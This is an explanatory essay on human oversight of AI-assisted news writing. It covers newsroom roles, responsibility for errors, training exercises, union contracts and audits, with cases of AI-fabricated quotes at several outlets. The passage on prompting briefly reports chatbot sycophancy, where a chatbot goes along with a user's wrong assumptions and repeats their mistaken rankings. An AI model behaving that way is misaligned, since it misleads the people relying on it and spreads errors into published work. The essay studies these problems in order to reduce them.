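The designs that work best may be the ones people most want to avoid. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and others in which forcing steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users found the most effective steps frustrating. The newer results are a little more encouraging, because the assumptions prompt didn't significantly increase the effort people reported, and they found it significantly less demanding than the two prompts together. But one interviewee, who had used it for less than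 an hour, called it "more annoying than helpful". A newsroom that tries a locked screen should therefore compare it with an ordinary one for several months, and ask which tools reporters used near deadline.

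## Who drafts, who checks and who answers for the result

A locked screen can make someone mark every claim in an AI summary as supported. How the newsroom divides the work determines whether that person knows enough to judge the claims and can hold the story if one is unsupported.

### Three parts of a role

A role in producing AI-assisted copy has three parts: what the person may decide, what they must know, and what they answer for. Suppose a colleague checks the swimming pool reporter's story. He may hold the story until the quotations match the recording, he needs the recording and 40 minutes to play the relevant parts, and he answers for any misquotation he lets through. The usual rule that a journalist reviews all AI output does not specify any of these parts.

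Sorrentino and colleagues describe editorial authority in similar terms. Decision rights are the power to select, order and frame what a newsroom publishes. Epistemic warrant concerns whose claims to knowledge people accept as legitimate. For example, readers believe a newspaper's report that the pool may close because they expect that a reporter heard the council leader say so. Responsibility concerns who must account for the result, which includes being able to trace how it came about and giving the people affected a way to contest it.

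Journalists can come to trust a fluent AI summary before anyone has checked whether it is true. A role description therefore needs to name the evidence a person must see before vouching for the text.

Sorrentino and colleagues argue that AI tools turn the journalist from an author into a validator, who still answers for the article but has less control over how it is written.

### Answering for work one could not check

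The mismatch can take several forms. A source-checker who finds a false quotation but can't hold the story has responsibility without the power to decide. The TV2 intern, who blamed herself for errors in her quiz, had responsibility without enough knowledge of the subject. A manager who doubles the number of AI drafts has the power to halve the time for each check, but his name isn't on the articles.

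Researchers use the term "responsibility gap" for harm that nobody can attribute to a particular person or system because so many contributed to it. According to Sorrentino and colleagues, when an AI-generated article leaves out critical context, working out who is responsible becomes "intractable". That seems too strong. Even if nobody can explain why a model dropped the county grant from the pool story, a newsroom that had assigned someone to compare the story with the recording would know whose check had failed. The gap is harder to close for a slanted angle or a missing speech, because newsrooms seldom assign anyone to look for those.

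The review also describes a "moral buffer", the distance people feel from a text that they didn't write but believe they have checked. A journalist can point to the tool's reasonable-sounding explanation as proof of her diligence, and her employer can point to its rule on human review, so each can hold the other responsible. The review also cites research in which journalists passed responsibility for AI to technical or legal teams.

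Sorrentino and colleagues recommend deciding early what each person's role is and which decisions they can make, and recording the decisions, so that responsibility is shared but still clear. They also argue that journalists have too little control if they can only approve or edit a tool's output, and that they should help choose its data, prompts and standards. They haven't tested whether the proposal reduces errors.

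### Roles for the swimming pool story

The table below shows one way to divide the work on the closure story in a newsroom that lets reporters draft with AI.

| Role | May use AI to | Must check | Can stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Transcribe, summarise, search documents and draft from her own notes | Every fact and quotation the tool supplied, against the recording or document | Yes, by withdrawing the story |
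| Independent source-checker | Find passages in the sources, but not judge whether the draft is accurate | Every quotation, and every claim about what somebody said or plans to do | Yes, until someone corrects or cuts the claim |
| Editor | Suggest headlines and cuts | The angle, fairness and omissions, and that the source-checker has seen the final wording | Yes, and only the editor can publish |
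| Tool owner | Run tests | That each tool works on the newsroom's own documents, before anyone uses it and after each update | No, but can switch off a tool |
| Standards lead | Nothing on this story | Disputes between the others, and serious complaints | Yes, even if the editor disagrees |

The source-checker is independent because he didn't write the story and he starts from the recording instead of the reporter's notes or the AI summary. A colleague at Ars Technica could have caught the error in minutes by opening Scott Shambaugh's blog, but would have found nothing wrong in Benj Edwards's notes.

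Suppose the published story wrongly says that the council "will close" the pool. If the reporter took "will" from the AI summary without playing the recording, she answers for the error, and the source-checker answers for missing it. If the draft was correct but the editor had a chatbot shorten it after the source check, the editor answers for the error. If an update made the transcription software drop words and nobody retested it, the tool owner is partly responsible too. And if the editor gave the source-checker ten minutes for a 40-minute job, the editor bears most of the blame for the missed check.

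The newspaper published the sentence and owes the council leader a correction, whoever made the mistake. Dividing responsibility inside the newsroom helps to prevent further errors, but the paper can't use it as an excuse to someone it has misquoted.

The arrangement costs money, because it takes a second journalist away from reporting for 40 minutes. It would be wasteful for a story about the pool's new opening hours, but it makes sense when a story reports contested claims or when an error could seriously harm someone.

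### A newsroom of four

Cabin Radio, in Yellowknife in northern Canada, has an editorial team of four. *What newsroom leaders say matters most in AI adoption* (Patterson, 2026) reports that its editor, Ollie Williams, is too busy with daily operations to research AI or meet staff to develop a formal policy. He said experimenting with AI comes far behind his other work. Patterson and a colleague interviewed leaders at 12 Canadian news organisations and found that smaller ones often rely on informal oversight. Patterson suggests that newsrooms with few resources start with a simple rule that the editor signs off all AI use.

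A rule that an editor must approve every use of AI is easy to remember and makes one person answerable. It could also take up a lot of that person's time. If three reporters each used AI ten times a day, for anything from a transcript to a headline, and each request took two minutes, the editor would spend an hour a day on approvals. The editor could instead give standing permission for a short list of uses and review only the others case by case.

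Five roles can fit four people if some of them double up:

| Person | Job on the pool story |
|---|---|
| Reporter A | Reports and drafts |
| Reporter B | Checks the sources, and swaps with A on another story |
| Reporter C | Owns the tools, for an hour or two a month |
| Editor | Edits, publishes and acts as standards lead |

The three reporters still have time for the source check. If they produce six AI-assisted stories a week that need one, and each check takes 25 minutes, they will spend 150 minutes a week on checks, or 50 minutes each. If B is ill and nobody else is free, A can write the story without AI or hold it until the next day. A newsroom that is short of checkers should use less AI that day, although staff will be tempted to use more.

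The problem is that the editor would have to rule on complaints about his or her own editing. Editors at neighbouring papers could hear those complaints for each other. Staff should also have one person they can easily find when they have a question. The Badger Herald, a student paper in Wisconsin, names its point person for generative AI in its policy, along with the two managing editors who support her.

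A journalist who works alone can't have an independent check. Newsberg (2026), a local news site with a single operator, explains in its AI policy that it needs "all the help we can get". Someone working alone could read quotations back to the people who said them, but nobody else will notice what she has overlooked, so she has more reason than a large newspaper to keep AI to tasks whose results she can check completely.

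A small newsroom can borrow a policy instead of writing one, but Tomás Dodds, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, warns against copying larger papers with different readers and business models. Staff also have to know the policy exists. Patterson cites an HEC Montréal study of more than 400 journalists, in which 36% didn't know whether their organisation had an AI policy.

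### The BBC, Czech Television and YLE

Large broadcasters have created jobs dedicated to overseeing AI. At the BBC, James Fletcher leads a responsible-AI team that covers the whole organisation, not just news. The team handles governance and risk, principles and policy, and evaluation and data science. A separate unit, Editorial Policy, is responsible for the editorial principles, and Fletcher told the Reuters Institute that his team's job is to ensure AI doesn't undermine them.

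Fletcher's team is closest to the tool owner in the role table, and Editorial Policy is closest to the standards lead. Because they are separate, the people who understand how a model behaves can report that it drops attributions 5% of the time, and the people who answer for the journalism can decide whether that is acceptable. If one team did both, it could come under pressure to lower the standard to suit a tool it had already recommended. But with two teams, each might assume the other has looked at a problem.

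Neither team checks every item. Fletcher said thousands of BBC staff make editorial decisions every day, mostly alone and mostly correctly, and go to a central team when they need support. He wants to extend this approach to AI. The approach suits problems that people recognise, such as whether to name a suspect. It will work less well for over-reliance, because a producer who has accepted a plausible but false sentence has no reason to ask for help.

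Czech Television, the public broadcaster, appointed Veronika Macurova Krizova as its first Responsible AI and Strategy Officer in January 2026. She is an intellectual property lawyer, and her job covers governance, AI literacy and the ethical adoption of AI. Staff benefit from having one person to ask, but the job is a lot of work for one person. Her title also doesn't show whether she can stop a tool or a story. If she can only advise, she shouldn't have to answer for what the newsroom does.

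Annika Ruoranen, who led work on responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE before becoming a consultant, said that middle managers there were already "super packed" with daily work and the quality of stories when she had to ask them to take on AI governance as well. Even when a central team defines roles well, it still depends on editors having time for the extra work. YLE would have had to relieve those managers of other duties or hire more of them.

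In the FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA survey, 57% of newsrooms had nobody representing AI in their organisation. The three broadcasters' arrangements come without figures on errors, so they show how a newsroom can organise oversight but not how much difference it makes.

### Who was to blame at the Wisconsin State Journal

On a Sunday in July 2025, the Wisconsin State Journal, a daily in Madison, ran a front-page story about plans to redevelop the Brayton Lot. The story contained AI-generated quotes and false details about the plans, according to City Cast Madison's *The Inside Story on the State Journal's AI Scandal* (2025). Later that day the paper replaced it with a re-reported version and added a note in which it blamed "unauthorized AI use" for information and quotes from a fabricated source. It then fired the reporter, Audrey Korte.

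Korte had used Microsoft's Copilot, which the paper's owner, Lee Enterprises, had installed on her computer. She told Isthmus, the Madison news organisation that broke the story, that she had no training or written policy. If so, it is fair to question the word "unauthorized", because staff who are given a tool without written rules have to guess which uses their employer has authorised.

Dodds takes a view between the two sides. He told the Center for Journalism Ethics that the "easy solution" is to blame the journalist for the error. He calls it "a fair argument" that there are basic things a journalist should know even without knowing how to use AI, but points out that she was working in an organisation with no clear guidelines, structures or training. Dodds runs a lab that helps newsrooms develop AI policies and tools, so one would expect him to favour such measures, but his point doesn't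 depend on that.

The best case for holding the reporter responsible starts with the fact that checking whether a source exists was a reporter's duty long before Copilot, and no one needs AI training to learn it. The reporter may also be the only person who knows which sentences came from a tool, and if she doesn't disclose this, her editor can't check those sentences more carefully. If a lack of training were a full excuse, a newspaper's worst-trained staff would be the least accountable, even when they misquoted people.

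Kelly McBride, an ethics specialist at the journalism institute Poynter, likewise called a reporter's deception in an earlier AI case at the Cody Enterprise in Wyoming "very similar to the old-fashioned ethical failures of plagiarism and fabrication". The comparison is weaker when the reporter doesn't know that the words are invented, as with the false Poilievre quote.

Even people who stress individual duty think employers have a role. McBride wanted editors to work closely with reporters and ask to see the reporters' notes when something seems off. Edward Malthouse, a professor at Northwestern University, said that journalists have "to take responsibility" for their content, but also that newsrooms need to educate people about the tools.

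The reporter and the employer can both be at fault, and blaming one doesn't reduce the other's share. Korte should have confirmed that her source was real, whether or not there was a policy. If her account is right, Lee should have told staff what Copilot was for and how it fails before installing it. With roles like those in the table, the editor who chose the story for the Sunday front page would also have had to ask whether a second person had checked the sources. Ars Technica's share of the blame seems smaller than Lee's, because it had a rule against AI-generated material and Edwards's job was covering AI.

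Firing a reporter doesn't help the next one, who gets the same computer and software. Judith Davidoff, the editor of Isthmus, responded to the case by preparing an AI policy for her own newsroom. Dodds held two sessions with her staff about how they did and didn't want to use AI, then began drafting a policy for them to review and finish. Starting with the staff's work should make it easier to write rules they can follow.

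### When employers reward using the tool

A reporter can have a clear duty to check AI output and still have good reasons to neglect it. VG in Norway required human approval of AI-generated content before publication, but it also had an AI-first rule for new ideas and a goal of getting 80% of its journalists to use AI. It regularly measured how many did, and Reisjå and Løvlie report that the share reached a record 60% during the 2025 election.

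VG's target counts use of AI tools, so a journalist who accepts a wrong answer adds as much to it as one who catches the mistake, while one who decides a task is better done by hand adds nothing. Good oversight depends on decisions like the one NRK's quiz maker made when he gave up on his tool, but at VG that decision would have counted against the target.

The AI-first rule affects the other part of the role, which depends on what a person knows. A colleague who hears an idea first may know, for example, that the council shelved the same plan in 2019. At VG, she hears it only after a chatbot has suggested an angle, and the reporter may already be attached to that angle. VG's AI manager also said the organisation needed to become more tolerant of errors caused by AI, which conflicts with asking staff to treat each one as a failure.

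There is no evidence that VG published more errors as a result. Journalists could meet the goal with harmless uses such as transcription, and people who use a tool often may learn where it goes wrong. But a manager who publishes a usage figure every week and never counts careful checks is telling staff that usage matters more than checking. VG could have reduced the conflict by counting a rejected AI draft as a success.

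McClatchy, an American publisher that owns 29 daily newspapers, now counts reporters' use of AI in their performance reviews, according to Straight Arrow's *Newspaper chain's executives tell journalists to accept AI or face ruin*. The company also has a "Content Scaling Agent" that repackages articles for different audiences and puts real reporters' bylines on the results, so those reporters answer to readers for text that a tool wrote.

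A union statement in Cascade Business News' *Lee Enterprises Seeks 'Flexibility' to Soften Stance Against Deepfakes* makes a similar complaint about Lee, the State Journal's owner. According to the union, Lee set performance goals requiring reporters at The Daily News in Longview, Washington, to use company-approved AI tools, and refused to put limits on AI into their contract, preferring an internal policy it could change. The statement gives only the union's side. It suggests that Lee has a policy, but doesn't show when Lee wrote it or whether Korte received it.

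### Union contracts and the Politico ruling

A contract can give journalists powers that a manager can't withdraw when the newsroom is busy. The strongest test so far is Politico's union contract, which staff ratified in 2024. It requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

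On 26 November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its union contract through its use of two AI products. *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (NewsGuild, 2025) gives the union's account of the findings. One product, "Live Summaries", covered the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate near the top of the homepage. No human edited the summaries, which ran outside the normal content system, and Politico left factual errors uncorrected. The other product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, gave paying subscribers 500-word reports that cited journalists' bylined work. These reports also had no editorial review, and the arbitrator found "glaring errors" in them.

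No journalist had the job of checking either product's text, and the staff whose reporting gave it credibility had no power to stop it. Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief said they respected the ruling, Press Gazette reports. After months of talks, the company agreed to shut down the report builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. But the ruling came more than a year after the union filed its first grievances in August 2024. Notice before launch would have been much more useful, because staff could have asked who would edit the summaries.

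In June 2026, about a month after a one-day strike, journalists at five McClatchy papers in Washington and Idaho won contract terms that bar the company from using AI to replace them, cut their hours or impersonate them. McClatchy must also tell readers when it uses AI-generated content, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *After yearlong union bargaining, Idaho Statesman news team reaches deal* (2026) reports that the company can't force reporters to use AI or set mandatory production quotas in performance reviews. When AI touches members' work, "we get to review it," said Michael Lycklama, who chairs the Idaho union.

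The ban on quotas may do as much for accuracy as the right to review AI copy, since a reporter who has to file a fixed number of stories has less time to review. The contracts cover only 52 union members, though, and during the talks McClatchy declined to set a policy on correcting errors in AI-created work, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Review also takes people with time to do it, and McClatchy has laid off staff. In Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's Post-Layoff Future*, an investigative reporter at the Sacramento Bee, a McClatchy paper, says that AI is "clearly part of the plan moving forward".

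Under the Philadelphia Inquirer's new contract, which staff approved by 156 votes to 4, union members must take part in developing and maintaining AI tools, and in creating or verifying AI-generated content. According to Editor and Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*, they can also remove their bylines from that content. This gives them a way to decline responsibility for it.

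Removing a byline is a limited remedy because the article still appears and readers no longer know whom to ask about it. But it can still put pressure on an employer. In October 2026, journalists at the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier in Ohio withheld their bylines for 14 days over an AI chatbot that their company was adding to stories on the papers' websites, according to Editor and Publisher's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines for 14 days over journalistic integrity concerns*.

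Contracts can also protect the people who draft stories but not those who check them. In talks at The Seattle Times, management has agreed that AI won't interview sources or write stories. The union says that copy editors still have no such protection, according to Kaste (2026), in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*. If the paper replaced its copy editors with software, every story would still have a human author, but fewer people would check it for mistakes.

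## What training can and cannot teach

A source-checker who can hold a story still has to notice its errors, and many people expect training to help with that. Alex Mahadevan, who leads AI work at Poynter, says in Gateway Journalism Review's *As AI in journalism takes root, safeguards and training are needed*, "We have seen many failures resulting from lack of AI literacy." AI literacy usually means the knowledge and skills to use AI and judge its output. But "AI training" covers several kinds of teaching, and some of it has little to do with catching mistakes.

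### Four aims under one name

Training can teach journalists how to operate a tool, teach them what errors it typically makes, or give them practice checking its output under deadline. It can also maintain the reporting skills they need to check that output.

Suppose the swimming pool reporter spends a morning learning to upload transcripts to a chatbot and write clear prompts. Her summaries get better, but she may then use the chatbot for more of her work without checking any of it more carefully.

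Better prompts can prevent some errors. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, or going along with what the user already believes. If a reporter asks why the council decided to close the pool, the chatbot may accept that the council has decided this, even if it hasn't. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested training in prompting and AI literacy on people who worked through a ranking task with a chatbot. Trained users got better advice because the chatbot copied their wrong rankings less often. But users' mistakes still spread into its answers, and people did worse on the task when that happened. The researchers conclude that such training may not be enough alone.

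*Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption Among Bangladeshi Journalists* (2025) distinguishes knowing how a tool fails from knowing how to operate it. A reporter who has learned that AI summaries often drop attributions knows to check those first. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes giving users plain reports on how a model is likely to behave, because few people can interpret a benchmark score of 85%. A newsroom could write a one-page version listing the errors its own staff found in the last 50 summaries.

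In the British survey, journalists who knew more about AI, judged by six true-or-false questions, tended to be more concerned about its ethical effects on journalism, while those who used it daily were considerably less concerned, according to the Reuters Institute. Concerned journalists don't necessarily check AI's work more carefully, and people who worry less may be the ones who choose to use it. Still, staff don't necessarily learn a tool's faults just by using it a lot.

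Practice under deadline addresses over-reliance most directly, because a reporter can know that AI summaries drop attributions and still not look for a missing one when time is short. Reporters also need to be able to read a council budget to check a summary of it, and such skills may fade if tools do all the reading. A morning of training on local government finance could therefore prevent more errors than a morning on prompts.

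### What newsrooms offer

In the same survey, from autumn 2024, 32% of UK journalists said that their main outlet provided AI training. The share was 57% at publicly owned outlets and 29% at private ones. It was 50% at outlets belonging to large groups, which can run one programme for the whole company, and 14% at independents. The figures don't show what the training covered, so an hour on transcription software could count the same as a week on verification.

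Poynter's ethics kit is a good example of training through policy. It starts with a statement of values, including accuracy, transparency and audience trust, followed by specific guidelines. Most of the policy is already written, and newsroom leaders fill in the blanks, for example by deciding whether to allow AI-generated illustrations. They also have to set up an AI committee. *Template for a basic newsroom generative AI policy* (McBride, Mahadevan and Elkins) asks newsrooms to send back their edited versions so that Poynter can see how they are getting on. In June 2025, Poynter added material for visual journalists and for people who build products such as chatbots, after newsrooms said that the editorial guidelines didn't answer those teams' questions (Poynter, 2025).

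Filling in the blanks in a policy is useful because it makes a newsroom argue about what it wants from AI. But an editor could complete the policy without comparing a faulty summary with its source.

Poynter also sells courses, including one that it said in a newsletter would help journalists "draft smarter and work faster". That promise is mostly about operating the tools. Poynter said its custom training covers audience research, transparency, a policy workshop and templates. It didn't advertise any practice on faulty copy, though a good teacher may well add some. Poynter will also lead a year-round programme on AI ethics and literacy with the journalism and technology network Hacks/Hackers.

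Hearst Newspapers in the United States ties its training more closely to particular tools. A team of a dozen journalists supports 28 daily papers and 50 weeklies, and its leader, Tim O'Rourke, told Gateway Journalism Review that it offers "focused training – what you should and shouldn't do". One of its tools transcribes and summarises public meetings, and reporters check that the quoted sections are correct. Such training can cover the errors that one tool makes in one task, but each member of the team has more than six papers to support.

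### Whether knowing about errors is enough

Controlled tests of whether training makes journalists accept fewer wrong outputs are hard to find. *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (2024) uses evidence from journalists, but it is about training in prompt writing, so it is mainly relevant to operating a tool.

Research on students is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI-literacy teaching improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint which found that a short AI-literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Both results could be right, because a student might learn to ask better follow-up questions, which counts as better regulation, and still believe a wrong answer.

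Known cases suggest that training is not enough. Benj Edwards covered AI for a living and still published false quotes. TV2 had trained its intern to assess AI output critically, but her quiz still went out with errors. One of the two television journalists in the study by Wang and colleagues kept a meaningless phrase in a script after attending training. These cases do not show that training is useless, because nobody counted the errors it helped these people catch.

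Radiology is a harder test, because radiologists train for years to judge images for themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

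| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, which is a good argument for keeping up professional skills. But even they got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The table probably overstates the harm, since correct suggestions may have helped people reach answers they would have missed alone. Reporters also have an advantage over radiologists, because a recording can settle what someone said more clearly than a second look at a scan can settle a diagnosis.

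### Rehearsing a breaking story

Scenario training puts people in an invented story and makes them decide what to check. Saniat Sohrawardi has turned the "Dungeons & Deepfakes" role-play into an interactive learning platform, where users work through AI-generated scenarios in structured exercises.

A scenario based on the anonymous video of the council leader could run like this:

1. The video arrives at 4.30pm with a message from the sender. The newsletter goes out at 5.15pm, and a rival site has already hinted at the story.
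2. The trainee chooses her checks, and each uses up some of the 45 minutes. Questioning the sender takes ten, looking for older copies takes ten, reaching the leader's office takes 15 and running a detector takes two.
3. Each check produces a clue. The detector gives a score of 92% for "AI-generated". The sender says that a friend filmed the video, but won't name the friend.
4. She publishes, holds or drops the story, and writes down why.
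5. She sees what the checks she skipped would have revealed, and an instructor goes through her reasons.

The University of Mississippi notes that a journalist in the original role-play can lose by publishing something false or by dismissing a real video. If every video in a course were fake, trainees would learn to reject everything, so about half of the videos should be genuine.

The instructor also needs to judge the trainee's checks separately from whether she reached the right answer. Suppose she runs only the detector, drops the story, and the video turns out to be fake. The same method would lead her to reject a genuine video that got a high score. Ordinary newsroom work would never teach her this, because nobody complains when a newspaper doesn't publish a fake.

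AI makes it easy to generate a new scenario for each trainee, so that colleagues can't pass on the answers. But the clues in a scenario may accidentally contradict each other, so somebody has to check them before an instructor marks a trainee wrong.

Sohrawardi ran a small pilot to test whether the platform was feasible, usable and promising for teaching. He found the approach workable but in need of refinement. The pilot doesn't show that people catch more fakes afterwards. A trial that did would also have to show that the game itself helped, since a printed checklist might work as well. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) notes that separate studies of such training often differ in both content and format, which makes them nearly impossible to compare. It compares five formats, including written instructions, games and learning from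 feedback.

### Students who took back their judgement

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada through a course in late 2025. The students built a web application in teams, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. Many didn't know the programming tools the project required, and some ended up with code they couldn't understand. A moderator later asked one group what they did when they couldn't validate AI output. One student answered, "Cross your fingers," and four others nodded.

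Halfway through the course, the teachers gave a lecture and a lab on working with AI. They taught students to research the problem, then have the AI write a plan for the team to review, and only then let it write code in small pieces, with the students checking each one. They also eased two deadlines after students complained.

Some students said these changes helped. One relied on AI less because the lighter workload left time to research things. Another said the professor's advice "got me thinking about how to use it properly". A team whose first attempt had "failed spectacularly" spent three hours together watching tutorials on the software framework they were using. They concluded only afterwards that AI couldn't handle the framework without more guidance. Learning the subject helped that team, much as learning to read a budget might help a reporter.

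This is weak evidence about newsroom training. The study had no comparison group. The lecture, the lab and the easier deadlines came at about the same time, and the students also gained several weeks of experience, so any of these could explain the change. The researchers didn't count how many students improved, and one student who found better ways of working said the team still relied heavily on AI.

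The students' accounts are also unreliable. In the study's focus groups, they repeatedly denied letting AI make decisions about their software's design, but when asked for examples, some described doing exactly that, such as asking AI which files the system needed and what to put in them. The problem hardly showed up in the multiple-choice surveys, because almost everyone agreed that AI had saved time or helped the team reach its goals. A newsroom that judges a training day by a feedback form is likely to get similarly reassuring answers.

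Programming also differs from journalism. Students often find out about a mistake because their code stops working, as that team's did, but reporters get no error message when they put a false sentence in an article.

Still, the students' complaints about time fit the quiz experiment in which a 30-second limit left people unable to correct a chatbot's mistakes. A newsroom that teaches a checking method should also give reporters time to use it.

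### A draft with five planted errors

A newsroom can find out more from a short exercise than from a feedback form. Each reporter gets a 400-word AI draft about the swimming pool, with extracts from the interview transcript, the council minutes and the budget report. The draft contains 25 claims. Twenty are correct, and the trainer has planted errors in the other five:

| In the draft | In the sources |
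|---|---|
| "We have let this building down," the council leader said. | He says nothing like it in the transcript. |
| The council will lose its county grant. | According to the minutes, the county decides in March. |
| The pool is beyond repair. | One councillor said so, and another disagreed. |
| Visits fell by a fifth as residents lost interest. | Visits did fall by a fifth, in a year when the pool shut for ten weeks of repairs. |
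| Closing the pool would save £200,000 a year. | The next line of the budget report adds £150,000 a year for taking schoolchildren to another pool. |

Several of the correct claims should look wrong, such as a real quote from a councillor who might have said he would sooner close the town hall. Reporters who check only what seems odd will waste time on the quote and miss the plausible error, the £150,000 figure. The instructions shouldn't give the number of errors, or people will stop looking once they have found five.

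The time limit is 15 minutes, which leaves 36 seconds for each claim. An error counts as caught only if the reporter marks the source passage that contradicts it, or notes that no passage supports it, so lucky guesses earn nothing. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{errors caught}}{5} - \frac{\text{correct claims wrongly changed}}{20}$$

A reporter who catches four errors and changes one correct claim scores 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A colleague who catches all five errors but also changes 12 correct claims scores 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Accepting the whole draft or changing all of it scores zero, so nobody can do well through suspicion alone. In the terms used earlier, the score is one minus the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates.

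Reporters should get feedback immediately, with each claim shown beside its source passage. In the chatbot quiz, immediate feedback combined with payment helped people reject wrong answers. The trainer should also show the reporter which correct claims she damaged and ask how she divided her time. Someone who spent six minutes on the opening paragraph needs different advice from someone who read everything but didn't notice a missing attribution.

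After three months, everyone repeats the exercise with a new draft. The second draft might be easier, so half of the staff should start with one draft and half with the other. A cautious newsroom could also withhold feedback from half of the staff until after the second round. If they improve as much as the staff who received feedback, the feedback probably wasn't the cause.

Five errors are too few to grade an individual. A reporter who catches 60% of errors in the long run will find three on average, but could easily find two or four on the day. With ten reporters there are 50 chances to catch an error in each round. If the group's true catch rate stays at 60%, the standard error of the change between rounds is about

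$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.10$$

or 10 percentage points, if each catch is independent of the others. A rise from 60% to 70% could therefore be chance, while a rise to 85% probably isn't. Managers also shouldn't use the scores in performance reviews, because reporters would then have a reason to share the answers.

The exercise takes each reporter about half an hour, including feedback, and somebody has to write the drafts. Reporters also do better on it than they would in ordinary work, because they know they are looking for errors and have the sources on the desk. It tests whether they can find mistakes, but a newsroom would have to plant errors in ordinary copy, without warning on the day, to learn whether they look for them. If reporters score well and false sentences still get into print, another course probably won't help, and the editor should find out how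 many minutes they get to check a story.

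## Audits, records and proof of review

An audit is a planned check of tools, working practice or published copy against a stated standard, with recorded results. Editors need audits to find out how reporters work on an ordinary day, which good results in a training exercise don't show. Few newsroom AI policies include clear oversight mechanisms, according to CNTI. In its briefing, Claudia Báez points to the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, where AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months.

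### Four questions

Newsrooms use the word "audit" for at least four different checks, each of which answers a different question.

| Question | Method | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool work? | Give it documents with known answers, and repeat the test after every update. | Staff may use the tool for tasks that nobody tested. |
| Do reviewers catch errors? | Plant known errors in copy and count how many they catch. | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. |
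| Is published copy sound? | Draw articles at random and check their claims against the sources. | Errors that reviewers caught don't show up, so nobody learns how close the newsroom came to printing them. |
| Did staff follow the rules? | Compare records of AI use and review with the policy. | Staff may leave uses out, and a completed form doesn't prove a careful check. |

A newsroom can pass some of these audits and fail others. Suppose a chatbot makes a mistake in one summary out of 50, which the tool owner considers acceptable, and the source-checker has signed a form for every story. The swimming pool story can still wrongly say that the council "will close" the pool, and only a check of published copy would find the mistake. If that check finds no mistakes, the editor can't tell whether her reviewers are careful or the tool made few errors that month.

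### The Vandermeersch case

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC for nine years and later ran the Irish business of its owner, Mediahuis. The company then made him its "Journalism and Society" fellow. In October 2025 he started a newsletter, in Dutch and English, about threats to journalism and how news organisations should handle mistakes. Some of his posts also appeared in Mediahuis newspapers.

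Vandermeersch explained in *I am admitting my mistake* that he summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's NotebookLM and then worked from the summaries, "trusting they were accurate". He published words from the summaries as direct quotations, a mistake he had repeatedly warned colleagues about.

In early March 2026 a Dutch freelancer, Menno van den Bos, contacted Columbia Journalism Review about a post on its "Journalism 2050" issue. The post quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists, but van den Bos couldn't find the quotes in the issue or anywhere else, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). It quoted Emily Bell, a Columbia University professor, as saying that journalism's next frontier was "not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". Bell told NRC that the line made her sound like an idiot and that she hoped she hadn't said it.

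NRC, Vandermeersch's old newspaper, then published its investigation, which compared the quotes in his newsletter with the news articles, scientific studies and other publications he cited for them. NRC found that 15 of his 53 posts contained quotes that were not in the cited publication. Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they hadn't said the words there or, as far as they could remember, anywhere else. The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* reports that dozens of quotes were involved. Mediahuis suspended him and removed eight of his articles from the Irish Independent's website and app. The Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph also took down posts they had published.

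NRC needed to ask the people quoted because a quote that is missing from the cited publication may still be real. Steven Rosenbaum's book, for example, cited the wrong source for a genuine quote from Meredith Broussard. The count of 15 posts includes only those with faulty quotes. NRC's comparison would have missed a summary that exaggerated a study's findings in the newsletter's own words.

Outsiders can't tell how the false quotes arose. Vandermeersch says he should have presented the words as paraphrases. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* asks whether the tools invented whole quotes or he turned summaries of people's views into direct speech, which would be a further failure on his part. Bell rejects the paraphrase explanation because she had said nothing he could have paraphrased. If he had saved the summaries,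 anyone could compare them with his posts.

Mediahuis would have passed an audit that only checked for written rules. Its guidelines tell journalists to make sure quotations match the words spoken and to correct mistakes promptly. But Vandermeersch had known for months that some quotes were wrong and had not corrected them. The editors who printed his articles had reported to him as chief executive until a few months earlier, so they may have been reluctant to question his work. An audit should cover senior people too, and someone who doesn't depend on them should run it.

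### How many articles to check

NRC covered all 53 posts. An editor with less time would check a sample. Suppose that someone at Mediahuis had drawn five of the posts at random and compared every quote with its source. Thirty-eight of the 53 posts had no known false quotes, so the probability of drawing only those was

$$\frac{38}{53}\times\frac{37}{52}\times\frac{36}{51}\times\frac{35}{50}\times\frac{34}{49} \approx 0.17$$

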